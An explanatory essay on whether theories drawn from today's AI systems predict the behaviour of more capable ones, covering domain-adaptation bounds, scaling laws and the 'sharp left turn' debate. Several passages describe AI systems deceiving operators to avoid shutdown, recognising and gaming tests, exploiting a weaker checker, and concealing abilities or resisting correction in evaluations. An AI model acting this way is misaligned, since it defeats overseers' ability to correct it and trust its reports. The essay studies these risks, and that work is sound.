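# Weak theories of intelligence: can what we know of today's AI systems predict the behaviour of more capable ones?

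## What would a theory of intelligence predict, and when would it stop holding?

A theory of intelligence is any general account that predicts what a learning or acting system will do from facts about its design, its training or the selection that produced it. The term covers both a line drawn through the test scores of five AI models and a theorem about what every competent agent must have in common. Some theories predict performance, meaning how well a system does on tasks that someone can score. Others predict conduct, meaning what the system does with its abilities, which aims it pursues and how it fails.

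Almost all the evidence for theories of intelligence comes from existing systems, but much of the interest in these theories concerns systems that nobody has built yet. A theory is weak if it fits the systems it came from but gives no good reason to expect it to hold for much more capable ones. ("Weak theory" is not an established technical term.) The difference matters for safety. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis that over 100 experts helped to shape, concludes that even developers often find it hard to predict how models acquire new capabilities or why they behave as they do. It also says it is unclear whether present safeguards will be effective enough for more capable systems.

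### How a model comes to be

Most of today's general-purpose AI systems use neural networks. A neural network is a program that passes data through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, which determines how much of one unit's signal reaches the next. The weights and some other adjustable numbers are the network's parameters. A large language model has billions of parameters, which are set by training rather than by hand. Training starts from random values. The network makes a prediction about an example, a formula measures the error as a single number called the loss, and the training program shifts every parameter slightly to lower the loss. A language model trains on stretches of text by predicting the next word, and the loss is high when the model gave the correct word a low probability.

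Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, reduce the recipe to four ingredients: an architecture (the layout of the network), a dataset, an objective (the loss) and a learning rule. The rule in its simplest form is

new parameters = old parameters − η × gradient of the loss

where the gradient records how steeply the loss rises as each parameter rises, and η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that all these steps take, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Nothing in the process is secret from the person running it, as Simon and colleagues stress: she can record every weight and every gradient. What defeats prediction is the number of parts and the way they interact, and this is why people look for theories that describe the result without following each parameter.

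Training on a large body of text gives a model broad knowledge. Developers then refine the model, and one of their main tools is reinforcement learning. The model produces an output or takes an action, which is scored, and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. The finished model's generalisation is how it behaves on inputs that were not in its training data. Bengio and colleagues define alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, so a model can score very well on tests of ability and still be badly aligned.

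### New inputs and new systems

Learning from examples works best when the future resembles the past. Standard learning theory assumes that it does, with training and test cases drawn from the same probability distribution. In *Prospective Learning*, the Future Learning Collective (2022) say this assumption has led to a rich set of theorems but is grossly inadequate for many real problems. The assumption fails when there is a distribution shift, which is a difference between the cases used to learn or fit something and the cases it is applied to.

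In the familiar kind of shift, the model stays fixed while its inputs change. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025), researchers trained a model on records from an academic hospital to predict which patients would be readmitted, then applied it at a safety-net hospital, which treats patients whether or not they can pay. Its accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, and by 15.4% in a subgroup that made up 41.8% of the new data. Part of the drop came from a feature that the software had extracted wrongly from the records. After the researchers corrected it, the drop linked to the changed mix of patients was no longer statistically significant.

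A theory can also undergo a shift, when someone finds a regularity in one range of systems and applies it to more capable ones. This kind of shift matters for weak theories of intelligence, and research on reading provides an unusually clear example.

Readers' eyes tend to rest longer on words that are hard to predict. One measure of this difficulty is a word's surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gave it in its context. For years researchers found that the better a language model predicted text, the better its surprisal values predicted human reading times. *On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models* (2020) confirmed this pattern for what were then state-of-the-art models, with perplexities between 30 and 100. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next word, so lower is better. A perplexity of 30 is equivalent to the uncertainty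 of choosing among 30 equally likely words. The pattern suggested that even better models would match human readers more closely.

*Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (2022) tested three families of models, GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT, and found that the larger models predicted text better but human reading times worse. The errors were mostly on nouns and adjectives, to which the large models gave higher probabilities than human reading times would suggest. According to *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026), which summarises earlier experiments by Oh and Schuler, the fit improves until a model has trained on about 2 billion words and gets steadily worse after that. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) reports that larger models also predict brain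 imaging data worse.

The regularity was real, and several groups had found it independently, but nothing in the data from the weaker models indicated that it would reverse. It reversed when the systems moved outside the range people had studied. One reversal does not show that reversals are common, and a bad estimate of reading times harms nobody. But a capability jump, a large rise in what AI systems can do between one generation or stage of training and the next, would quickly take them outside the studied range.

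### What a good fit guarantees

For shifts in a model's inputs, learning theory has a precise result about how much past success is worth. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a classifier trained on cases from a source domain and used on cases from a target domain. Their example is a spam filter that learns from the mail of current users and then goes to work for a new one. Leaving aside a correction for limited samples, the bound for a classifier h is

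ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The left side is the target error, the share of the new user's mail that the filter will misclassify. The source error ε_S(h) is the share of the current users' mail that it misclassifies.

The divergence d(S, T) measures how different the two bodies of mail are, but only in ways that matter to filters of the type in question. Any two filters that the learning method could have produced will disagree with each other on some fraction of the old mail and some fraction of the new. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these two fractions for any such pair, and the ½ in the formula cancels the factor of two. The last term, λ, is the source error plus the target error of the single filter that would do best on both domains together.

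Suppose the trained filter errs on 2% of the old mail, and the pair of filters whose rate of disagreement changes most between the old mail and the new disagrees on 10% of the old and 40% of the new. The divergence is then 0.60, and half of it is 0.30. If the best single filter errs on 2% of the old mail and 3% of the new, λ is 0.05. The target error is therefore at most 0.02 + 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.37.

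The same numbers illustrate the proof. The trained filter and the best filter each misclassify 2% of the old mail, so they disagree on at most 4% of it. The move to new mail can raise that disagreement by at most 30 percentage points, to 34%. The best filter misclassifies 3% of the new mail, so the trained filter misclassifies at most 37%. A filter that was right 98% of the time on the old mail is therefore guaranteed to be right at least 63% of the time on the new mail. It may well do better, since the bound gives the maximum error, not the expected one.

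For intelligence, a theory takes the place of the filter, the AI systems that people have studied take the place of the old mail, and much more capable systems take the place of the new. A good fit to past systems makes the first term small but does not affect the other two. Measuring the same models more carefully, or fitting the same curve more tightly, does not reduce the distance to future systems. The λ term is perhaps more worrying, because it depends on whether any single theory of the kind under consideration is right about both groups. For example, no theory in which the match to human readers always rises with a model's quality fits the models on both sides of the 2-billion-word mark, so choosing more skilfully among such theories would not have helped.

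λ also can't be checked in advance. Ben-David and colleagues point out that estimating it takes correctly labelled cases from the target domain, and anyone with enough of those wouldn't need a classifier from another domain. In their own experiments on Amazon product reviews, they treated λ as negligible, reasonably, because the words people use to praise a book also count as praise for a deep fryer. The disputes about AI are largely over whether anything stays that fixed between weak and strong systems.

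The lesson does not depend on this one formula. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a family of bounds on the target error, expressed in terms of the source error and some measure of the distance between domains. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) note in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that success depends on similarities between the two distributions, and examine which assumptions about those distributions a learner needs.

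This is only an analogy, and it is loose in several places. The theorem is about yes-or-no classification, whereas theories of AI predict quantities, abilities and aims. It assumes independent draws from each domain, but engineers build each AI model on the lessons of the last. It also lets the user estimate the divergence by training a second classifier to tell the domains apart, but this requires unlabelled cases from the target domain, and we have none from future AI systems. Machine-learning researchers call this harder situation domain generalisation. There have been only a few generations of leading AI models, and *Domain Generalisation via Domain Adaptation* (2023) says that a few source domains are rarely enough to estimate the population they came from.

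The bound's numerical value can also be useless. For two of the product categories in the Amazon experiments, the distance term alone was well above one half, the error rate of a coin flip, although the bound did correctly show that more distant categories gave worse results. When the right-hand side is large, the theory may still hold, but its fit alone is not enough reason to trust it. Confidence has to come from something else, such as a derivation from premises that will still be true of the new systems.

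### How a theory comes to be weak

Some laws of physics hold only under certain conditions. Under Hooke's law, doubling the weight on a spring doubles how far it stretches. This holds until the load is heavy enough to deform the metal, after which the spring stretches out of proportion and does not return to its old length. A theory's regime of validity is the range of systems and conditions in which tests or arguments support its predictions. Hooke's law is good science because engineers know its regime and stay inside it. Simon and colleagues compare Hooke's law, Boyle's law and Ohm's law to scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a model's loss or score to its size, data or computing power. They hope for a physics-like theory of training, which they call learning mechanics, and they require it to be explicit about what it cannot describe.

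The plainest way for a theory of AI to be weak is to rest on a narrow range of evidence, just as someone who tested a spring with only light weights would never discover where Hooke's law stops holding. Some researchers predicted reading times and brain activity from a model's vectors (its internal lists of numbers) instead of its surprisal, and here too better models seemed to fit the human data better. But *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data* (2025) notes that one such study gave no results above 1.6 billion parameters for the type of model that best predicted the human data. With models several times larger, the trend reversed.

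The same research found that vector length was a hidden variable. Larger models have longer vectors, and a statistical fit tends to improve when it has more numbers to work with, whatever they mean. When the researchers compared each trained model with an untrained network of the same size, the apparent advantage of the larger models became a disadvantage. Vector length had gone unnoticed because it grew in step with size, but a variable can also go unnoticed because it stays constant. A theory that derived a model's abilities from its size, data and training compute could ignore what developers did afterwards, as long as that stayed roughly the same. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from refinement after the initial training and from extra computing power at the time of use. The older data could not have shown how much those would matter.

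A theory may also describe a surface regularity and miss its cause. Trained models can make this mistake. The detectors tested in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* did well on unseen X-rays from their own dataset but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals, apparently because they had relied on cues specific to where the images came from. Human theorists can make the same mistake. One explanation of the reading-time reversal is that language models first learn the ordinary statistics of language, which readers share, and later learn rare words more thoroughly than any reader does. If so, the rule that better models match people better was a by-product of an early stage of learning and stopped holding when that stage ended. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) lists a second explanation,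 that large models err in opposite directions on names and on grammatical words such as "the", and *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* reports that the cause is still not fully understood.

Theories of AI have mostly assumed that systems behave the same way whether or not they are being tested, which was a safe assumption for weak systems. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. A theory fitted to test results may therefore predict only how models behave in tests. Unlike the other faults, this one can result from greater capability itself, so a long record of good behaviour from models that could not recognise a test is poor evidence about how a model that can recognise one will behave.

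## Why might understanding gained from weaker systems fail for stronger ones?

A safety measure can depend on a system's weakness without anyone noticing, because nothing goes wrong while the system stays weak. Scott Garrabrant (2018), then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, introduced terms for this problem in *Robustness to Scale*. He wanted anyone proposing a design for a safe AI system to ask whether it would still work, or at least fail gracefully, if the system's capabilities changed.

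### Robustness to scale

The most obvious change is an increase in capability. A design is robust to scaling up if its safety does not depend on the system being too weak to cause trouble. Garrabrant suggests checking this by imagining what would happen if the system pushed whatever it optimises to the maximum. Suppose engineers reward a system for one thing and add restrictions so that the easiest way to earn the reward has a side effect they want. A weak system earns the reward the easy way and produces the side effect, but a stronger one finds a way round the restrictions and can then earn the reward without the side effect.

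Other designs work only if the system is strong enough. One example is a system that predicts what certain people would approve of and carries out only the plans it expects them to approve of. If its predictions were perfect, it would never do anything they would object to, but errors can multiply as it builds predictions on top of each other, until it pursues a goal that looks random. If each prediction were right 99% of the time and the errors were independent, all the predictions in a chain of 100 would be right only about 37% of the time. Such a design lacks robustness to scaling down, and research plans can lack it too. For example, researchers who could interpret everything inside a network would catch any dangerous plan, but they might miss one if they could interpret only most of the network.

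A system can also fail when its parts improve at different rates, a problem Garrabrant calls a lack of robustness to relative scale. His example is a system in which one component suggests plans and another looks for faults in them. If the suggester becomes much stronger than the checker, it may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses, even though the checker has not become worse. Adam Shimi later reviewed the essay and doubted that relative scale was so fundamental, since components with the same training should end up similarly strong.

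The essay proposes these tests but doesn't argue at length that future AI will fail them. Its author thought in 2018 that AI capability was near the bottom of an S-shaped curve, so large differences could appear quickly. He also accepted that people might have to rely on designs that fail the tests, and take care not to push those designs too far.

### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, argued this at greater length in 2022. He predicted a "sharp left turn", a stage at which a system's capabilities generalise far beyond its training but its alignment does not.

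His argument starts with the breadth of general intelligence. He expects that a team will eventually build a system that can master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world, probably without specific training in its most impressive feats. His precedent is that evolution never selected humans for rocket engineering, yet they reached the Moon with brains that had evolved for other purposes.

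Soares argues that many abilities arrive together because systems learn the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully from very different tasks. These lessons share a simple logical structure, much as the laws of arithmetic underlie countless facts about adding and dividing apples. Capability therefore has what he calls an attractor well. An attractor is a state that a process reaches from many starting points, as a marble comes to rest at the bottom of a bowl wherever you let go of it.

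Many kinds of training correct bad reasoning because it leads to failure at nearly every task. The same doesn't hold for a system's aim, since good reasoning can serve almost any aim. A system with the wrong aim fails only by the standards of people who wanted a different one.

The last step in the argument is that greater capability could undo the constraints that training has put in place. Soares imagines a company that trains its systems in video games and simulations. They pursue objectives that the operators describe in English, allow certain characters to remove them from a game, refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft and give correct answers to moral questions. The company concludes that alignment was easy. Then a system becomes generally competent and can work out that a shutdown would stop it from achieving its aims. This gives it a reason to avoid shutdown, which would hold for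 nearly any aim and which competes with its trained habit of accepting shutdown. Soares expects the habit to give way, and the system to deceive its operators where that is useful. The kind of generality that separates people from chimpanzees would be enough for this to happen, even if the system never rewrote its own code.

The main support for the argument is an analogy with human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever increased inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of an organism's genes reach later generations, including the copies that relatives carry. Our ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and in their surroundings both drives increased fitness. They had no concept of fitness, so they couldn't have pursued it deliberately. People now have the concept, but they still use condoms to have sex without reproducing. Clever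 people are often eager to make their beliefs more accurate, as Soares points out, but hardly any of them want to stop enjoying food and eat only as much as reproduction requires. An observer who thought our ancestors were pursuing fitness would have been wrong, because their drives were only correlated with it, and nothing they did would have revealed the mistake.

In a follow-up essay, Soares applies the argument to current research plans, though he warns that he has probably misdescribed some of them. One imagined critic points out that every training step, if people score the behaviour properly, moves a system towards both competence and good aims. Soares replies that many of the later gains may not come from training steps, in the same way that much of what people can do today depends on culture and textbooks, not on genes. Another plan is to train a second system to report what the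 first one knows, so that researchers can catch deception early. He similarly worries that the first system might develop concepts that the second could not interpret. Critics also point out that alignment and capability are tightly coupled in present methods, but he sees little reason to expect this to last.

### Soares's three obstacles

In 2023 Soares explained why he doubted that a better theory of AI would replace today's weak ones in time. Researchers once tried to develop a working theory of cognition, he says, and failed. Their successors train enormous networks on enormous amounts of data, which doesn't require them to understand minds.

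One obstacle to reviving the older ambition is that understanding a network helps researchers make it more capable as well as better aligned. A researcher who works out how a network reaches its answers will see where it is inefficient as well as where its aims have gone wrong. Soares guesses that the big gains in capability will come first, in which case alignment research will always lag behind.

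Another is that outsiders can't easily tell a real solution from a fake one. He pictures one company boasting that its model rarely says bad words, another that its model can't yet deceive people in tests, and a third that its AIs will do the alignment research. A regulator has no good way of ranking these claims. She would have a better chance if several teams had detailed rival theories and had proved themselves, for instance by predicting strange failures before anyone observed them.

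Finally, a theory of cognition must at some point work on the first attempt that matters. Soares compares this to making Bob the dictator of a country after a trial as the pretend dictator of his town. Because his neighbours can still beat him up during the trial, it doesn't show what he will do with an army. Newtonian mechanics had passed an enormous number of tests before physicists found that it fails near the speed of light, and the warnings were slight, such as a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. But it is accurate enough to put a satellite into orbit. Soares concludes that the first high-stakes use of AI should be as undemanding as possible, which amounts to staying close to the conditions under which people have tested the theory.

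Some of these obstacles don't depend on a sharp left turn. Even if Bob acquired his army gradually, the trial in the town would still be a poor test of what he would do with the army.

### Does evolution tell us anything about AI?

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, argued against the evolutionary analogy in a 2023 essay that won first prize in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. He accepts that human capabilities leapt ahead, but he thinks we know why and that the cause is absent from AI training.

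Pope attributes the leap to the removal of an extraordinary blockage. In most animals, death destroys everything the brain learned, but human culture let some of it through. The explanation rests on a rough calculation. If a brain makes two small updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one small change to the mix of genes in the population. If only one part in 10,000 of what brains learned survived from each generation to the next, culture would still accumulate information about 100,000 times faster than genes did.

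AI developers have no such blockage to remove. They put most of their computing power into training a single large model, rather than running a billion steps of learning, deleting the result and then making one adjustment to the design. Each leading model also uses several times as much computing power as the one before, so even a perfect way of passing on the old model's learning would not produce a comparable surge. To repeat what evolution did, Pope says, a developer would have to create an inner learning process with no reference to human values in its objective, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process and leave it unsupervised. He argues that evolution therefore teaches us little about the safety of AI systems that are not built this way.

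He also denies that modern humans are an example of a trained system that went wrong in new surroundings. Each modern person's brain learns afresh, from different experiences than a Stone Age person's, so comparing the two means comparing two training runs, not one system in training and then in use.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replied that Pope had made the conditions for a repeat far too strict. He argues that the inner process only has to outpace whatever is supposed to keep it in check. Nobody has to create it deliberately, and it need not be a billion times stronger than the outer one. Nor is he reassured that each brain learns afresh, because developers also train every new model on new data with new methods. If aims depend so heavily on those details, the good conduct of the last model is weaker evidence of how the next will behave.

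He also argues that if humans had reached their present abilities steadily over millions of years, consciously pursuing genetic fitness throughout, people would have cited this as a reason for optimism about AI. The opposite history must therefore be some evidence against optimism. This seems right, but the evidence may be weak. Evolution is a single case, and a known peculiarity of it explains a good deal of its abruptness. Some aims also survived, since people still avoid pain and injury, including from new dangers such as cars. Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace dispute that humans have abandoned what selection favoured, though Steven Byrnes, who reviewed the debate, points out that anyone who really wanted to maximise genetic fitness would bid their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor.

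Pope thinks progress could be rapid if AI systems do AI research or seek out new data to train on. He expects progress from either source to be less abrupt than the human leap and to leave room for experiments. Mowshowitz thinks both closely resemble what humans did when they began to teach each other.

Some simple mathematics shows why a smooth trend doesn't settle the matter. Suppose each improvement in AI leads, through the research it makes possible, to r further improvements of the same size. One initial improvement then yields

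1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

in total, as long as r is below 1. At r = 0.5 the total is 2, at 0.8 it is 5, and at 0.9 it is 10. At r = 1 it has no limit. A steady rise in r would look unremarkable for a long time and then produce an explosion. But the formula assumes that r stays the same as the improvements accumulate. If the easy discoveries run out first, r falls and the series peters out. The human leap can't tell us which will happen in AI research, and neither can a smooth curve drawn from the years when r was small.

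### Is judging easier than doing?

In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), AI researcher Beren Millidge argues the reverse of Soares's central claim. His argument was prompted by a passing remark, in a paper on training language models, that the reward model (a network that scores outputs) usually generalises better than the policy (the model that produces them).

He gives several reasons for this. A reward model is often a small addition to a large network, sometimes just a single layer, which suggests that judging takes less learning than acting. A judge can also be cautious and mark anything uncertain as bad, but an agent that avoids all uncertainty will get little done. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and children know what they want long before they can get it. People also discuss their values constantly, so a language model learns about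 them along with everything else in its training text.

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) supports the point about judging. It reports that an evaluator trained on mathematics problems of difficulty levels 1 to 3 was effective at scoring attempted solutions to problems at levels 4 and 5. This is encouraging, although mathematics problems have right answers and the step in difficulty was modest.

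Millidge also cited AI agents' struggles with long real-world tasks, but that part of his case now looks weaker. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes continued exponential growth in capabilities. But it also reports that more capable models have been better aligned on several measures, as Millidge would expect, though it argues that alignment has not improved enough to match the higher stakes.

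The argument's main weakness is that it infers what a system wants from what it knows. A con artist may understand his victims' values perfectly well without sharing them. Soares had already discounted the ability to answer moral questions for this reason, and Millidge himself says that he doesn't fully understand how training instils values in an agent. He also warns that a policy trained to maximise a reward model's score may find outputs that the model wrongly scores highly, especially since the policy is usually the stronger network. This is the same problem as Garrabrant's suggester and checker, and it answers Shimi's doubt, at least for systems in which developers give most of the learning capacity to one of the two networks.

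*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a more recent essay written at the AI company Goodfire, explains how a model's knowledge could become more accurate while its values stay flawed, even with no sudden jump. Suppose a model learns from its training data the false rule that answers to problems with logarithms nearly always begin with the digit 2. If it later relies on this rule while modelling a suspension bridge, its answer will conflict with other results or its code will fail, and a capable model will find the error and stop trusting the rule. Now suppose that training meant to make a model kind also taught it to make users dependent on it. The model may well notice this tendency, but nothing fails as a result. Whether it tries to change depends on what it already values, so there is no outside standard to correct an error in those values.

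The essay adds that training may not select for good values. A system with something like human empathy might stop partway through ten million calculus exercises to consider whether it should be doing something more worthwhile, and it would then score lower than a system with stranger aims that never paused. General intelligence raises the score on nearly any task, even a badly designed one, but sincere good will raises it only if the developers design the scoring with great care.

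### Who does the correcting?

Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues to how advanced AI might work, wrote his review in early 2025. He traces much of the disagreement to an assumption about who checks a system's new ideas as it learns.

Byrnes says that a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, even without new data. They generate ideas, select the ones that make sense and build further ideas on those. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, could do something similar because the rules of chess determine who has won. Philosophy, military strategy and business have no comparable rules for determining success, and people in these fields rely on judgement, which itself improves with practice. Byrnes thought the public AI models of the time could not do all of this to any significant degree.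 They could generate ideas, but they depended on people for much of the selecting and accumulating.

Byrnes thinks the optimists have a good case while people play that part, because someone can respond to each new idea as it appears. Preferences can also extend well beyond abilities. Byrnes, for example, doesn't know how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. The pessimists are thinking of a system that runs the whole process alone. As it learned, it would discover options and ways of thinking that nobody had considered during its training, so it would keep creating new distribution shifts for itself. An obedient disposition that held up in training might not hold up under those shifts.

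Some optimists reply that performance rises only slowly with computing power, which leaves time to correct each generation of models. Byrnes answers that models could also become more capable by learning without supervision, as humans did. Human brains have barely changed in 100,000 years, but people have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons without an outsider teaching them. He expects the transition to take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years, but fears that people will waste that time.

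Byrnes shares Pope's doubts about evolution as a model of AI training. He prefers to imagine a designer who gives early humans a taste for sugar and a drive to explore, tests them in prehistoric Africa, and returns 100,000 years later to find ice cream and video games. The drives still work, but their results would surprise her. AI developers have an advantage she lacked, because they can inspect, test and supervise a system while it runs. Byrnes agrees that close supervision would make a big difference if it proved practical, but he leans towards pessimism because he doubts that people could keep up with a system learning so much on its own.

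### Can anything count against the argument?

Soares expects AI systems to do better and better on measures of alignment before the sharp left turn. So critics can fairly ask what would prove him wrong, a question he also raises himself. He says that a technical understanding of intelligence could undermine his view. So could seeing AI pass certain thresholds of capability without a sharp left turn, though he can't specify the thresholds and only hopes to recognise them. A full superintelligence that had never taken the turn would convince him, but too late to be useful. He admits that this is an inconvenient property for a theory.

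Probability theory helps to separate what is reasonable here from what isn't. An observation changes the odds between two hypotheses according to

new odds = old odds × P(observation if a turn is coming) / P(observation if it isn't)

If good results on today's alignment tests have a 90% probability under both hypotheses, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and the results don't change the odds. Soares can therefore reasonably set such results aside, especially since he said in advance that he would. But bad results then have a 10% probability under both hypotheses, so they can't support his view either. Bad results can be evidence for a view only if good results are evidence against it.

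The claim as a whole is meaningful but hard to test in time, because testing it requires cases from the target domain, as does estimating the λ term in Ben-David's bound. Parts of it are easier to test. Pope listed eight alignment techniques and eleven advances in capability, predicted that none of the advances would catastrophically interfere with any of the techniques, and suggested measuring the interference between randomly chosen pairs. He made an exception for methods that depend on the details of a network's internal structure, because a new architecture might well make them fail. Mowshowitz gives some weight to the good record so far, since a bad one would have been alarming, but all of it comes from systems of broadly similar capability.

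### What survives without a sudden jump

The premise with the most direct support is that capability and alignment can vary separately. *No More, No Less* (2026) tested whether AI agents would use relevant hints in their surroundings and ignore unrelated instructions. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 73% and 70% of the tasks on a standard benchmark, but they scored 23% and 72% on alignment. GPT-5.5 used hints better than any other model tested, but it also often followed the unrelated instructions. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026), 39% of the variation in alignment between models was independent of capability on each of two sets of tasks, although one result fell just short of statistical significance. Neither comparison shows that alignment declines as a system becomes more capable. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 may reflect choices their developers made.

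Evidence that alignment generalises less well than capability is more limited, and concerns new inputs more than new abilities. *LLM Alignment--Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) reports that when researchers transformed the inputs, models became worse at refusing harmful requests, resisting pressure from users and avoiding stereotypes, but kept much of their competence. Few experiments have tracked whether alignment lasts through extensive further training. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), for example, did not test whether its improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

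The claim that a capable system will turn against its constraints relies mostly on an argument about incentives, along with staged tests. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that models in such tests have concealed their abilities and resisted correction, but that no study has shown a lasting malign objective in a deployed model. Progress on known failures doesn't guarantee much about others. Anthropic reports substantial improvement on its original blackmail tests, but concerning behaviour in newly simulated settings. The idea that capabilities will surge and constraints will fail at the same stage rests almost entirely on the analogy with human evolution.

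Much of the worry remains without that analogy. Capabilities could grow smoothly and still bring options that no earlier system had, as Bob's army did, and the behaviour of earlier systems would be little guide to how a new one would use them. Failures would still tend to expose errors in a model's reasoning, but they might not expose errors in its aims. Gradual progress would give developers time to find and correct those errors, which is the hope behind proposals to advance by small steps, but this helps only if the errors show up while a system is still too weak to hide them or do great harm.

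## How well does the performance of small models predict that of large ones?

Building more capable models in small steps is safer if developers can roughly predict from one model what the next will be able to do. Developers are best at predicting a model's loss. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its loss is the average surprisal (negative log probability) of the correct next token. As models and their training data grow, the loss falls along a smooth curve that a short formula describes well. Scores on tasks matter more to people who use or regulate the models, but they are much harder to predict.

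### The scaling law for loss

The most widely used formula comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The term A/N^α is the part of the loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the part due to its limited training data. The exponents α and β determine how fast these terms shrink as N and D grow. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited size and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

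The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports constants fitted to more than 400 models: E ≈ 1.69, A ≈ 406.4, B ≈ 410.7, α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the size term is 0.354 and the data term is 0.536, so the predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.354 + 0.536 = 2.58. In an extrapolation to Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the size term falls to 0.083 and the data term to 0.163, which gives a loss of 1.94. The predicted perplexity improves from about 13 to about 7.

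Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so Chinchilla needed 4,900 times as much computing power as the small model. A further tenfold increase in both N and D would take 100 times as much computing power as Chinchilla and lower the loss only to 1.81, nearly all of which is E.

This calculation illustrates the formula but doesn't test it. Testing it requires forecasting a large model's loss before the model exists. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately forecast the final loss of GPT-4, then its most capable model. It said it made the forecast soon after training began, from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The company didn't publish GPT-4's size or training compute, so outsiders couldn't verify the claim.

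Extrapolations of loss have also gone wrong. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers with growing budgets should increase the number of parameters much faster than the amount of data. The Chinchilla work found that the two should grow at about the same rate, and that most large models of the time had trained on far too little text. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Kaplan and colleagues had extrapolated from measurements taken early in training, before the models had finished improving, which favoured large models trained for fewer steps.

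The constants don't transfer well to other training data either. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refitted the formula to models trained on a different collection of web text, with α and β forced to be equal. For the same computing budget, the predicted optimal model size was 40 billion parameters under the original fit and 70 billion under the new one.

Even on the original data, a close fit is easier to get than a good forecast. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula described the runs well when fitted to all of them. When fitted only to runs that used less computing power, it was worse at predicting those that used more, and the errors grew with the gap in computing power. This is the difference between source error and target error in Ben-David's bound. Still, a formula with five constants that works at all across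 a thousandfold range is the best result the study of scaling has produced.

### From loss to scores

Knowing that a model's loss will be 1.94 doesn't tell anyone whether it can answer questions about chemistry. Researchers usually add a second step, in which they predict the score on a task from the loss. In the best case the relationship is

score = a × e^(cx) + b

where x measures how badly the model predicts some validation text (text kept out of its training) and a, b and c are fitted constants. After this transformation the points lie on a straight line, and a straight line is easy to extend.

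Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier project by Gadre and colleagues, most of them well-known tests of reading, reasoning and common sense. Performance improved smoothly and predictably with scale on only 18 of them (39%).

The other 28 tasks fell into five irregular patterns. On some, scores got worse as the loss improved, which researchers call inverse scaling. On others, scores changed direction as the loss improved. Some tasks improved, but too noisily for a fitted line to mean much, and some showed no trend. The last group had breakthroughs, in which the score stayed low and then climbed steeply along an S-shaped curve. A forecaster who has seen only the flat part of such a curve can't tell whether or when the score will climb.

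*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) points out that scores averaged over many tasks tend to follow smooth curves even when scores on individual tasks plateau or decline. So a developer may be able to forecast a model's overall score quite well and still be wrong about a particular ability, and safety often depends on particular abilities.

Lourie, Hu and Cho also found that the choice of validation text could reverse a conclusion. They compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. The RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner when the researchers plotted CoQA scores against loss on C4, but the C4 models seemed to improve sooner when they plotted the same scores against loss on code in 100 programming languages. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the two groups followed the same curve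 with one validation text and separate curves with the other.

How performance is measured can also make a trend look regular or irregular. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second project, by Magnusson and colleagues, and Lourie and colleagues plotted both sets of models on the same axes. Scores on CommonsenseQA changed direction in the first project but followed a clean scaling law in the second, which offered more answer choices, among other differences. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second project, but only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

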